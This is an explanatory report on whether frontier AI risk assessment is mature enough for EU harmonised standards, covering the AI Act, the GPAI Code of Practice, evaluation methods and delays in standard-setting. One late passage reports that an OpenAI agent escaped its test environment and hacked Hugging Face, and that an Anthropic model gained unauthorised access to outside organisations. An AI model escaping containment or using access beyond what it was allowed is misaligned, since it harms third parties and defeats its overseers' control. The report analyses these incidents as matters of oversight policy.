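# Whether Frontier AI Risk Assessment Is Mature Enough for Harmonised Standards

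## What a harmonised standard does and what maturity means

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. In large part it works the way EU law works for toys, lifts and medical devices. Legislators state what a product must achieve, and technical experts outside the legislature write down how to achieve it. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and coding agents. Its heaviest duties fall on companies that offer the most capable of these, known as frontier models. These companies must look for ways their models could cause large-scale damage, measure the danger and reduce it. The Act provides for a European standard that could one day spell out how. Whether people know enough yet to write it depends partly on what the standard would do legally, but mostly on the scientific question of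 whether the measurements work.

### How EU product law divides the work

In *Standard Setting*, Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022) describe a division of labour in which legislators demand certain safety outcomes and tell providers to use the generally acknowledged state of the art to reach them, but leave the methods to experts in the field. If the methods change, experts can revise the standard without reopening the law.

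The European Commission, the Union's executive, first sends the European standards organisations a request that specifies which part of the law to cover and sets a delivery date. For AI, two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC, draft the standards through a joint committee, JTC 21. Its experts come from the national standards bodies and are not paid by CEN or CENELEC, and a draft moves forward only once they reach consensus. The national bodies then comment on the draft and later vote on the revised text. If the vote succeeds, CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, which is still only a technical document that a company may buy and follow. The Commission then checks it against the request and the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, where EU law is published.

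That citation gives the standard its legal effect, as Soler Garrido, de Nigris and colleagues explain in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024). A company that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity. Authorities and courts start from the position that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers, and anyone who disagrees has to show that it doesn't. Using the standard is voluntary, but a company that interprets the law for itself has to persuade the authority without that presumption.

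The presumption of conformity applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations", according to the current wording in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*. This limit matters more in an unsettled field because working groups sometimes settle disputes by leaving out the disputed material, as Pouget and colleagues mention. Where experts disagree about a lot, the resulting standard would probably pass every vote but cover only the easy parts of the law.

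The opposite failure, in which a standard contains a poor test, is worse. Once the Commission has cited a standard, a company that correctly carries out a poor test gets the same presumption of conformity as a company that carries out a good one. An authority that suspects the test misses the danger has to prove it against a standard that the national bodies voted for and the Commission approved. This is much of the case for caution about early standards.

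### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* describes this as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of such models. It has a significant impact on the Union market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it can spread at scale along the value chain. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating point operations (single arithmetic steps). Farrell and Emborg estimated in a guide updated in August 2025 that eleven companies worldwide had models above that threshold.

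These companies have four duties on top of those that apply to every general-purpose model. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces them from the consolidated text of July 2026:

- They must evaluate the model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm.
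- They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, whether the risk stems from developing the model, putting it on the market or using it.
- They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, without undue delay.
- They must protect the model, and the physical infrastructure it runs on, with an adequate level of cybersecurity.

The first duty requires protocols to be both standardised and state of the art, which is an awkward combination. A protocol becomes standardised when people stop changing it for a while. If the state of the art changes every few months, a protocol may already be out of date by the time it is standardised. The duty has applied since August 2025, with no harmonised standard in place to specify which protocols satisfy it.

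### Standards, common specifications and codes of practice

Article 40 obliges the Commission to request standards for the high-risk systems that most of the Act covers and, "as applicable", for general-purpose models. Farrell and Emborg reported in August 2025 that the Commission had yet to draft a request for the models, and they expected those standards in August 2027 at the earliest.

If the standards organisations fail to deliver, the Commission can write the technical rules itself, as "common specifications". According to the European Commission's *Article 41* page, it can do so only if it has already requested a standard and no suitable one has been cited or is expected to be cited soon. In addition, either no organisation must have accepted the request, or the standard must have come late, dealt insufficiently with fundamental rights or not matched the request. A common specification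 brings the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard but leaves providers less freedom, because a provider that departs from it must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. The Commission must repeal the specification once it cites a standard on the same subject. It cannot use Article 41 for general-purpose models unless it has first requested standards on them.

Codes of practice can exist much sooner than harmonised standards. Under Article 56 as amended (Holistic AI, *Article 56*), the AI Office invites providers to draw up a code, and civil society, academics and other experts may help. The Commission then assesses whether the code covers the obligations and publishes the result. If no adequate code had appeared, the Commission could have set common rules itself. The Code for general-purpose models dates from 10 July 2025, and the European Commission and the AI Board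 have both confirmed that it is adequate. Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. A provider that uses neither the code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

Signing the Code does not, however, give a provider the presumption of conformity, which Article 55(2) attaches to standards alone. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, states in recital 41 that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

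The contrary claim is still easy to find. The law firm RPC wrote in *Navigating the AI Act* (2025) that providers who sign the Code and comply with it "will be deemed to comply" with the Act. A headline in LexisNexis' *EU General-Purpose AI Draft Code* (2024) listed "Presumption of Conformity" first among the draft's features. Other lawyers correctly rejected this view. Taylor Wessing (2025) warned that the Code is no "safe harbour", and Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) states that adherence brings no presumption. Part of the confusion may come from the Commission's former power, removed by the 2026 amendment, to approve a code and give it "general validity within the Union", in the old wording preserved on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Farrell and Emborg found it unclear what legal effect this would have had.

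Signatories do benefit from increased trust, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether they keep to the Code. Farrell and Emborg add that the Commission may count a signatory's commitments in its favour when setting a fine, and that other providers may receive more requests for information. These benefits concern how the Commission supervises providers. If it doubts a signatory's risk assessment, it does not have to rebut a presumption of conformity first.

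### Four kinds of standard

The word "standard" covers documents that do quite different jobs. A vocabulary standard defines terms. The shoe trade has one, so that tanneries, factories and shops mean the same part when they write "upper". A process standard lists steps that an organisation must carry out and document. The best-known is ISO 9001, on quality management. A bakery can be certified to it even if its bread is mediocre, as long as it bakes in a controlled and recorded way.

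A test-method standard specifies how to measure something. To find out whether a shirt's dye will run in the wash, a laboratory washes a swatch using a specified temperature, detergent and time, then compares its colour with a reference scale. Any other laboratory that follows the standard should get about the same result. A performance standard also sets a pass mark. For example, a bicycle helmet passes if a dummy head wearing it is dropped from a set height and the head's peak acceleration stays below a set limit.

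A pass mark requires a test method, and a test method requires agreement on what to measure. Process standards depend much less on either, so they tend to look feasible early. Pouget and colleagues contrast this with food safety, where experts can set a limit, in parts per million, on the lead a laboratory may find in a food, and non-experts can then apply the rule. They think such limits are unlikely in the standards for high-risk AI systems, because the field is too diverse and lacks decades of experience with stable products. Those standards will probably prescribe processes that need expert judgement to carry out well. Frontier models have an even shorter history, so the argument presumably applies more strongly to them. But process standards also depend on measurement, because a step such as "evaluate the model for dangerous capabilities" is only as useful as the evaluations that people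 can perform.

### How an evaluation works

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model could help a criminal break into company networks. It builds a practice network with planted weaknesses, has the model attack it and counts the break-ins. This is a capability evaluation. It measures what the model can do, not what the model tends to do unprompted or the harm that would result in the real world.

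The model needs software that lets it run commands, keep notes and submit an answer, and something has to score the result. Evaluators call this surrounding software the harness. Elicitation is the effort to draw out the model's best performance through better prompts, more tools, further training or a bigger computing budget. It can change the result a lot, for example when a bigger budget allows more attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds 5% of the time on a single try will therefore succeed at least once about 92% of the time for a patient criminal who runs it fifty times.

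Criminals broke into networks before language models existed, so the developer may want to know the uplift, meaning how much better people do with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Measuring it requires comparing a group that has the model with a group that doesn't. If 2 in 100 people succeed without the model and 6 in 100 succeed with it, the developer can report the uplift as four percentage points or as a threefold increase, and the two figures give very different impressions.

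Validity is the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure, here a step towards real harm. Results from a practice network with no defenders watching may be poor evidence of what a model could do against a bank. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Reproducibility is the degree to which different evaluators get the same result for the same model. The fifty-tries example shows how two competent teams can get different results without either making a mistake. A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which the developer commits to act, for instance by holding back a release or adding safeguards such as filters, monitoring and limits on access.

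### Five questions

The Act contains no test of when a method is ready for a standard. The following yardstick is this reference's own:

1. Is there an agreed definition of what is measured?
2. Does the test bear on real harm?
3. Do different evaluators agree?
4. Is there an agreed threshold?
5. Does the method stay valid longer than a standard takes to revise?

Lead in food illustrates five good answers. Everybody means the same element by "lead", doctors know what it does to the body, competent laboratories get close to the same figure from the same sample, regulators have set limits, and lead will be the same substance in ten years.

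No experiment can settle the fourth question. Evaluators could measure the uplift from a model precisely and still disagree about how much of it a society should accept, or who should decide. The fifth question rarely arises for product standards. Farrell and Emborg say that writing a European standard takes up to three years in many cases, and longer for technical subjects such as this one. A revision might be faster, but a practice network that separates dangerous models from harmless ones today is no use in a standard if every new model can break into it by the time of the vote.

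A "no" does not rule out every kind of standard. A vocabulary needs only the first question answered. A test method needs the first and third answered, and also the second if it is to support a legal presumption about risk. A performance standard needs all five. A process standard can be written without agreed thresholds and goes out of date more slowly. But the authorities then presume that a company which took the right steps has dealt with the risk.

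Article 55 also requires mitigation. Even a good measurement of the danger in an unprotected model leaves open whether anyone can verify the mitigation's effect. Suppose a filter stops 99 of the 100 attacks that a developer's testers devised. That result covers only those testers' attacks at the time of the test. A helmet's protection is easier to verify because pavement does not adapt to the helmet's design. People who attack a model's safeguards look for weaknesses and share what works, so verifying a safeguard would need either evidence about attacks that nobody has tried yet or a method of retesting that keeps up with the attackers.

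## The EU code of practice for models with systemic risk

No harmonised standard exists for frontier risk assessment, and the Code's Safety and Security chapter is the closest thing Europe has to a draft of one. Its numbered clauses cover what a standard would have to cover, and companies already follow them.

Drafting the code was much quicker than drafting a standard in committee. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office led the work from July 2024 and published the code a year later, after three rounds of consultation with more than 1,400 participants and over 1,600 written submissions, according to the European Commission. National standards bodies did not have to reach consensus on the text.

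*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out ten commitments. Seven follow a sequence from writing a risk framework to reporting on a finished model. The other three cover who is responsible inside the company, how it reports serious incidents and what records it keeps.

### What the Code fixes

The Code is precise about dates:

| Task | Deadline |
|---|---|
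| Approve the risk framework | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model, and at least two weeks before release |
| Give the AI Office the framework | Five business days after approval |
| Give the AI Office a report on the model | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts the company's good faith and has an interim report |
| Update that report | At least every six months for the company's most capable models, with some exceptions |
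| Reassess the framework | Every 12 months from release, or sooner if there is reason to doubt it |
| Report a serious incident | Two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

The Code also requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents enabled by a model; loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model; large-scale cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Signatories must look for further risks, such as those to privacy or public mental health.

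Most of the other numbers in the Code concern staffing, record-keeping and computer security. For example, the Code sets a minimum strength for encryption and expects a company to be able to prevent theft by about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. It sets no numerical limit on how dangerous a model may be before a company has to hold it back. Its example of a quantitative risk estimate contains only placeholders, "X-Y%" by "X-Y EUR damage".

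### What "appropriate" means

Much of the rest of the code depends on how a few adjectives are interpreted. Signatories must run evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", write "appropriate" risk scenarios and leave a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk". The glossary defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of these models accept as best at the time, and "state of the art" as the forefront of research and technology beyond best practice. An "appropriate" measure is one that is suitable and necessary for its purpose, whether it follows best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Recital (a) narrows this a little, because appropriate measures will often have to reach the state of the art unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk.

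These definitions don't specify any evaluation to run. A company has to find out what the leading developers and researchers are doing this year and do at least that. The text won't go out of date when the methods change, but a company can't tell from it whether it has done enough.

The code's recitals acknowledge that the science is still developing. In recital (f), signatories recognise that determining the most effective methods for keeping these models safe "remains an evolving challenge". Recital (g) invokes the precautionary principle, particularly for risks where scientific data are too scarce or too poor for a complete assessment. Either statement would be unusual in a standard for an established product such as a bicycle helmet. Recital (d) lets signatories rely on international standards "to the extent they cover the provisions of this Chapter", so they could use a good test method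 once such a standard includes one.

*EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, notes that the final version has less detail about risk frameworks than earlier drafts and puts more weight on general principles. The firm suggests that the Commission may be hoping companies will reach their own consensus, and complains of "a lack of clarity" in the meantime.

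### One model in two companies

Suppose two competent companies, Alder and Birch, have trained identical coding models. Both have signed the Code and intend to follow it. If they reach different conclusions about the model, the difference must come from choices the Code leaves to them. This example considers only the risk of cyber attacks.

Each company first writes its framework, which describes how it manages risk across all its models. The framework has to name trigger points at which the company will run quick tests, and set risk tiers (the Code's name for thresholds) with the safeguards required at each tier. It also has to estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. Alder runs its quick tests every month, while Birch runs them each time it doubles the computing power used for training. Alder's estimate is a range of dates and Birch's is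 a probability distribution. The Code explicitly allows all of these. For simplicity, assume that both companies choose the same tier, which a model reaches if it breaks into a practice network in at least half of the trials, although the Code doesn't require them to agree on this either.

Next, the two companies identify the risks. Both must assess cyber offence, even if one considers it far-fetched, because it is one of the four specified risks.

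Then they write scenarios of how the harm could happen. The number and level of detail only have to be appropriate. Alder writes one scenario, about a criminal gang that extorts money from hospitals. Birch writes five, including one about a foreign intelligence service that attacks a power grid. Both comply. When the companies test the model, they must elicit its capabilities at least as skilfully as the attackers in their scenarios would. A company that imagines weaker attackers therefore has a lower minimum to meet, although its elicitation must also be state of the art.

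For the analysis, companies gather background information, evaluate the model, work out how it could cause harm, and estimate how likely and how severe that harm would be. They keep monitoring after release. The Code gives question sets, practice tasks, adversarial testing and studies of human uplift as examples of evaluation methods, and lets the company choose. Alder and Birch both use a practice network, and their model gets in on 5% of single attempts. Alder allows ten attempts per trial because the gang in its scenario would soon move on to an easier victim. Birch allows fifty because an intelligence service has time to keep trying. If the attempts are independent, the model would break in during about 40% of Alder's trials and 92% of Birch's.

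The Code's rules on scientific rigour may not catch this. They require internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, but the glossary defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and test conditions. Repeating Alder's test with ten attempts will give about 40%, and repeating Birch's with fifty will give about 92%, so both tests are reproducible. One way a company may show external validity is to document how its test environment differs from the real world. That information is useful, but documenting the differences doesn't make the test a better guide to real attacks.

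The two companies must also use independent external evaluators unless an exception applies. If the evaluators question the number of attempts, they might expose the gap between the companies' results. Even then, the companies may express their final risk estimates in forms that are hard to compare. Alder can call the risk "moderate" while Birch gives a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros.

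Each company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. Alder's model, at 40%, is ten percentage points below the tier, which Alder treats as its safety margin. Birch's is far above the tier. The AI Office could object that ten attempts are too few or that ten points are too thin a margin, since the Code requires companies to allow for tests that understate a model's abilities. It might well win that argument, but the word "appropriate" doesn't settle it. Two careful companies could therefore test the same model against the same threshold and reach opposite conclusions, and each could make a serious case that it had complied.

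Birch now has to add safeguards and repeat identification, analysis and acceptance before it may release the model. It could filter requests, admit only vetted security firms or train the model to refuse, as long as the result is "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Alder also needs appropriate safeguards but can justify lighter ones. Both companies have less freedom in how they protect their models from theft. An appendix lists specific controls, such as multi-factor authentication, and a company that departs from one must achieve the same objective another way. The drafters could presumably list these controls because specialists in ordinary computer security have had decades to settle on them.

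The last step before release is a report to the AI Office. Both companies must explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable and under what conditions it would stop being acceptable. They must also describe how they tested the model and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Because the reports follow the same outline, an official comparing them could see that the companies disagree because one used ten attempts and the other used fifty. Making such disagreements visible to the AI Office is probably the Code's most valuable feature, though it cannot make the companies agree.

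The public will see much less. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticises the rule that companies publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to deal with systemic risks. It also points out that companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but finds it reassuring that they must do so in advance, which it says stops them from loosening their limits just before a release. This is a little too generous, because a signatory may update its framework at any time. It must record what it changed and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approval, so the Office would at least find out about a loosened limit.

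### Who signed, and what happened next

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies as full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Many of the smaller signatories probably don't have a model above the systemic-risk threshold, so the safety chapter would not yet apply to them.

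The AI Office chairs a Taskforce of signatories, which was set up so that companies apply the Code coherently. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that at the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office presented ways to learn about risk from how people use a model after release. Participants also discussed clauses that let a company relax its limits when a competitor takes more risk.

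The Taskforce would also be a good place to produce shared forecasts. The Code allows companies to use forecasts made with other providers when they estimate when they will pass the next tier. But if Alder's next tier is defined by a break-in at a hospital and Birch's by a blackout, the two companies would need to agree on a third event to forecast together. Shared forecasting could therefore push companies towards shared thresholds, which would be more useful to a future standard than the forecasts.

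Even the most prescriptive parts of the Code have needed explanation. Measure 8.1 covers who in a company oversees, owns, monitors and checks systemic risk. It describes an arrangement of committees and executives in some detail, and a company that adopts it as appropriate for its risks counts as having fulfilled the measure. This is a small presumption of compliance, the only one in the Code. Yet in October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret the commitment that contains this measure. The report analyses the wording, context and purpose of the text, draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1, where it finds the greatest need for clarification. The clause on "state-of-the-art" evaluation is less prescriptive and will surely need more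 interpretation.

For the first year, the AI Office treated signatories who had not yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith. Shortly before that year ended, OpenAI described how its safety work aligns with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. They include fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

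The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety and about twenty on copyright. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* quotes her confirming that OpenAI, Anthropic and companies from China were among the recipients.

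Two incidents that summer had made the questions urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office found that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

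Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such cases, with some arguing that it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official says happened with Hugging Face. This reading fits poorly with the Code, under which signatories manage risk throughout development, because the Commission could not enforce that part of the Code until something had already gone wrong.

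These cases don't yet establish what counts as an appropriate evaluation, because the AI Office has only requested information. But it has begun to fill in the open terms itself, supplying some of the detail that would normally come from a standards committee. Virkkunen said that because models have become harder to assess, the office accompanied its questions to companies with guidance on how external evaluation should work.

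### The Commission's decision to wait

By November 2025, the Commission had decided to wait for feedback on how the Code worked in practice before launching standards for general-purpose models (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*). Bertuzzi warned that companies might lack legal certainty until at least 2030, and that advances in technology and changes to the rules could make the standards less relevant by the time they arrived.

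The complaint about uncertainty is fair. Companies now risk large fines under a text whose central terms have no settled meaning, and signing the Code only partly protects them. Even a company willing to spend whatever safety requires can't find out in advance whether ten attempts are enough.

An early standard would not have answered that question, though. If CEN and CENELEC had copied the Code's wording into a harmonised standard, both Alder and Birch could have claimed the presumption of conformity, and nobody would have learned more about the model. To set a number of attempts instead, the drafters would have needed evidence about how persistent real attackers are and how much their success depends on persistence. Waiting makes sense if the AI Office uses the time to gather such evidence, and the reports that companies must submit are a good place to start.

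There is still no public sign of a request for standards on general-purpose models, but in October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to standard-setting in general. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, the changes would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, allow interim outputs to support conformity and clarify when the Commission may use common specifications. The European Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal. Even at the faster pace, a request made at the start of 2027 would produce a standard in about 2031.

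## How long European AI standards have taken, against the pace of model releases

European standards take six years on average, but that figure covers pipes and toys as well as software. JTC 21's work on high-risk AI is a better guide to how long a frontier standard would take. The high-risk category includes systems for employment, education, law enforcement and border management (Mondaq, *EU AI Act News*, 2026), as well as the AI safety components of products such as medical devices.

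A program that ranks job applicants ought to be easier to write standards for than a frontier model. It has one purpose, its maker knows roughly who will use it, and courts have heard arguments about unfair hiring for decades. Nobody can list everything people will do with a frontier model. If standards for the job-ranking program are slow, standards for frontier models are unlikely to be faster. The comparison is imperfect because JTC 21 had to cover ten topics at once, and a standardisation request for frontier models might cover fewer.

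### Almost 41 months to the first citation

CEN and CENELEC set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission sent its standardisation request on 22 May 2023 and asked for the final report by 30 April 2025. *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) records that the two organisations told the Commission about "significant delays" in September 2024. The decision replaced the original request and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks later. It also gave CEN and CENELEC two months to submit an updated work programme, so the plan could have arrived about a week before the work was due.

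The requested standards cover risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. CEN and CENELEC missed the August deadline too. In October 2025 they announced exceptional measures to speed up the work. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts, and CEN and CENELEC could publish a standard straight after a positive vote at public enquiry, without the usual second vote. The draft on quality management entered public enquiry on 30 October 2025, the first of the requested standards to reach that stage.

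In February 2026 the Commission still had no standard to cite. It first cited one in October: EN 18286:2026, on quality management. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October, almost 41 months after the original request and more than 17 months after the original deadline. Companies that follow the standard get a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, on quality management systems, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the start of December. By then, no citation had been publicly reported for the other nine items on the list. The request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may have to extend it again.

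EN 18286 is a process standard about how a company organises its work. The outstanding items include accuracy and robustness, which drafters have to say how to measure. We would expect this order if measurement is the hard part, although a single citation is weak evidence. Quality management also had a head start, because companies in other industries have followed standards on it for decades.

### Moving the legal deadline

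The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reports that on 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed changing this timetable. The proposal came during the dates scheduled for JTC 21's plenary meeting in Copenhagen, 18 to 21 November (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11*, 2025).

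Parliament and the Council agreed on 7 May 2026 to delay the deadlines. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, a delay of sixteen months, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products, a delay of one year. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines.

Missing standards were a main reason for the delay, but the legislators gave others. Recital 2, as reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament’s first reading* (2026), attributes the heavy compliance burden to late standards and to the late establishment of national governance and conformity assessment. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations* (2026) reports that the law also mentions the absence of common specifications and other guidance.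 Even if every standard had been finished, companies in some countries would therefore have lacked a supervisory authority. But without the Omnibus, the first duties would have applied eleven weeks before the Commission announced its first citation.

Because of the delay, someone whose job application goes through a badly designed ranking program must wait sixteen months longer for the Act's safeguards. This problem doesn't currently affect Article 55, because its duties already apply and companies can rely on the Code. If frontier companies came to depend on a harmonised standard instead, they could use the same argument for postponement whenever the standard was late.

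### Why it took so long

Part of the delay came from starting before the law was final. The Commission sent its request more than a year before Parliament and the Council adopted the Act, and JTC 21 began drafting standards based on the proposed text. The Commission later had to revise the technical requirements in the request to match the final text. A request for frontier AI standards would avoid this problem, because Article 55 is already law.

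The consensus procedure was probably a bigger cause. JTC 21 includes companies that sell AI, consumer organisations, trade unions and public authorities, which have good reasons to want different things. The clearest evidence that the procedure caused delay is that CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to move drafts to a small group and skip a vote. Those changes add no technical knowledge, so the two organisations evidently thought they could save time on procedure alone. How much time they saved is unclear, since only one standard has been cited so far.

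The evidence about scarce experts is less direct. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission stressed that turning the law into technical specifications takes highly technical people and industry expertise. It also acknowledged that groups representing consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment struggle with the length of the work, its cost and a lack of standardisation skills. The EU gives the European Trade Union Confederation about €366,000 a year for standardisation on all subjects, which can't pay for many AI specialists. The shortage would probably be worse for frontier models, because most people who have tested an unreleased model for dangerous capabilities work for its developer or for one of a few outside evaluators.

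The Commission's assessment also added work. In February 2025, less than three months before the original deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. The Commission also ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on AI management, was unsuitable for Article 17 because its concept of risk and overall objective differed fundamentally from the Act's. JTC 21 therefore could not simply adopt the international text for that requirement.

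Early review makes drafting harder but can prevent a later rejection, so not all of this should be counted as delay caused by the Commission. When the Commission relied on outside consultants in the past, it often found such faults only after a standard was finished, and then had to reject it or send it back.

According to the Commission, the checklist for this review requires a standard to be clear enough to "leave no room for arbitrary choices" and its tests to be reproducible and objectively verifiable. A frontier standard that copied the Code's open wording would probably fail, because Alder and Birch would be as free to disagree as they are now. Applying the checklist strictly would therefore make a vague standard less likely, but a specific one could take years of research.

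The last cause is a lack of scientific methods. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025) says that detailed specifications such as test methods for high-risk AI were being developed for the first time, "in particular" for risks to fundamental rights. The final decision says only that the matters are "technically complex and novel". The draft's wording is more useful because it explains why skilled drafters with plenty of time might still have got stuck. For example, a committee can agree that a recruitment system should not discriminate without knowing how to test whether it does.

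The draft also defines the "state of the art" for these standards as accepted good practice based on consolidated findings. This need not include research that is still experimental or technologically immature, but the Code's definition refers to the forefront of research. If the Commission used the draft's definition in a frontier request, the harmonised standard could require older and better-established tests than the Code does. That may be sensible for a document that carries a presumption of conformity, but a company could then follow the standard while omitting a newer evaluation that the Code would have required.

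Money and simpler procedures can address several of these causes, but they can't guarantee that researchers will develop a missing test method by a deadline. The lack of test methods is therefore the most important cause for frontier models.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Outsiders can't easily check how much each cause contributed, because JTC 21 works largely in private. ETUC coordinates a newsletter meant to make the process more accessible, but it warns that ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards body for details.

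Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, argued in *Bias baked in* (2025) that the technology industry dominates the drafting of the standards. On 16 July 2025 it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the public to see the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 26 September, according to her case page, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2025).

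The Commission replied in February 2026 that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The questionnaire behind this figure was run by the committee's inclusiveness group, and its results are on a platform that requires a login. The Commission has no official statistics, and the membership list doesn't show professional affiliations. Even a correct headcount wouldn't show who has the most influence, because a few well-funded experts who attend every meeting can write much of a standard's text.

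The Commission also argued against applying the rules for its own expert groups. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude the companies that build AI systems. This is a good reason to let those companies take part, but not to keep their names secret. The Commission's separate argument for confidentiality is that releasing working papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

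In April 2026 Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked to meet Commission officials about these questions. Her letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), notes that the EU's Court of Justice has found an overriding public interest in access to approved harmonised standards. The court has not decided whether this also applies to agendas, minutes or participant lists. On 27 November she asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

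More openness would be especially useful for a frontier standard. If a draft contains no test for loss of control, the drafters may have left it out because no valid test exists or because companies objected to the cost. The published standard would look the same in both cases, so readers could learn the reason only from the minutes.

### How many leaders in one drafting cycle

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the lead on this index changed hands 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

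A three-year drafting cycle lasts about 156 weeks, enough for 22 seven-week tenures. The table shows the same calculation for other periods. These figures assume that seven weeks remains typical and are not forecasts.

| Period | Length | Seven-week tenures |
|---|---|---|
| Start of public enquiry to citation, EN 18286 | About 51 weeks | 7 |
| Three-year drafting cycle | 3 years | 22 |
| Request to citation, EN 18286 | Almost 41 months | 25 |
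| Average under the Commission's proposed reform | 4 years | 30 |
| Current average for European standards | 6 years | 45 |

The table gives a sense of the pace of model releases, but it doesn't count how often anyone would use the standard. The lead can change when one company beats another by a very small margin, so 22 changes don't mean 22 large jumps in capability, let alone in danger. Companies also release models that never take the lead, and those above the systemic-risk threshold need an assessment too.

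A good objection to this comparison is that a standard doesn't go out of date just because new products appear. Kettle makers release new models every year, and laboratories can test them all for the risk of electric shock in the same way, because electricity and the human body haven't changed. If the same test still separated dangerous AI models from harmless ones after 22 changes of leader, the speed of releases would be no argument against a harmonised standard.

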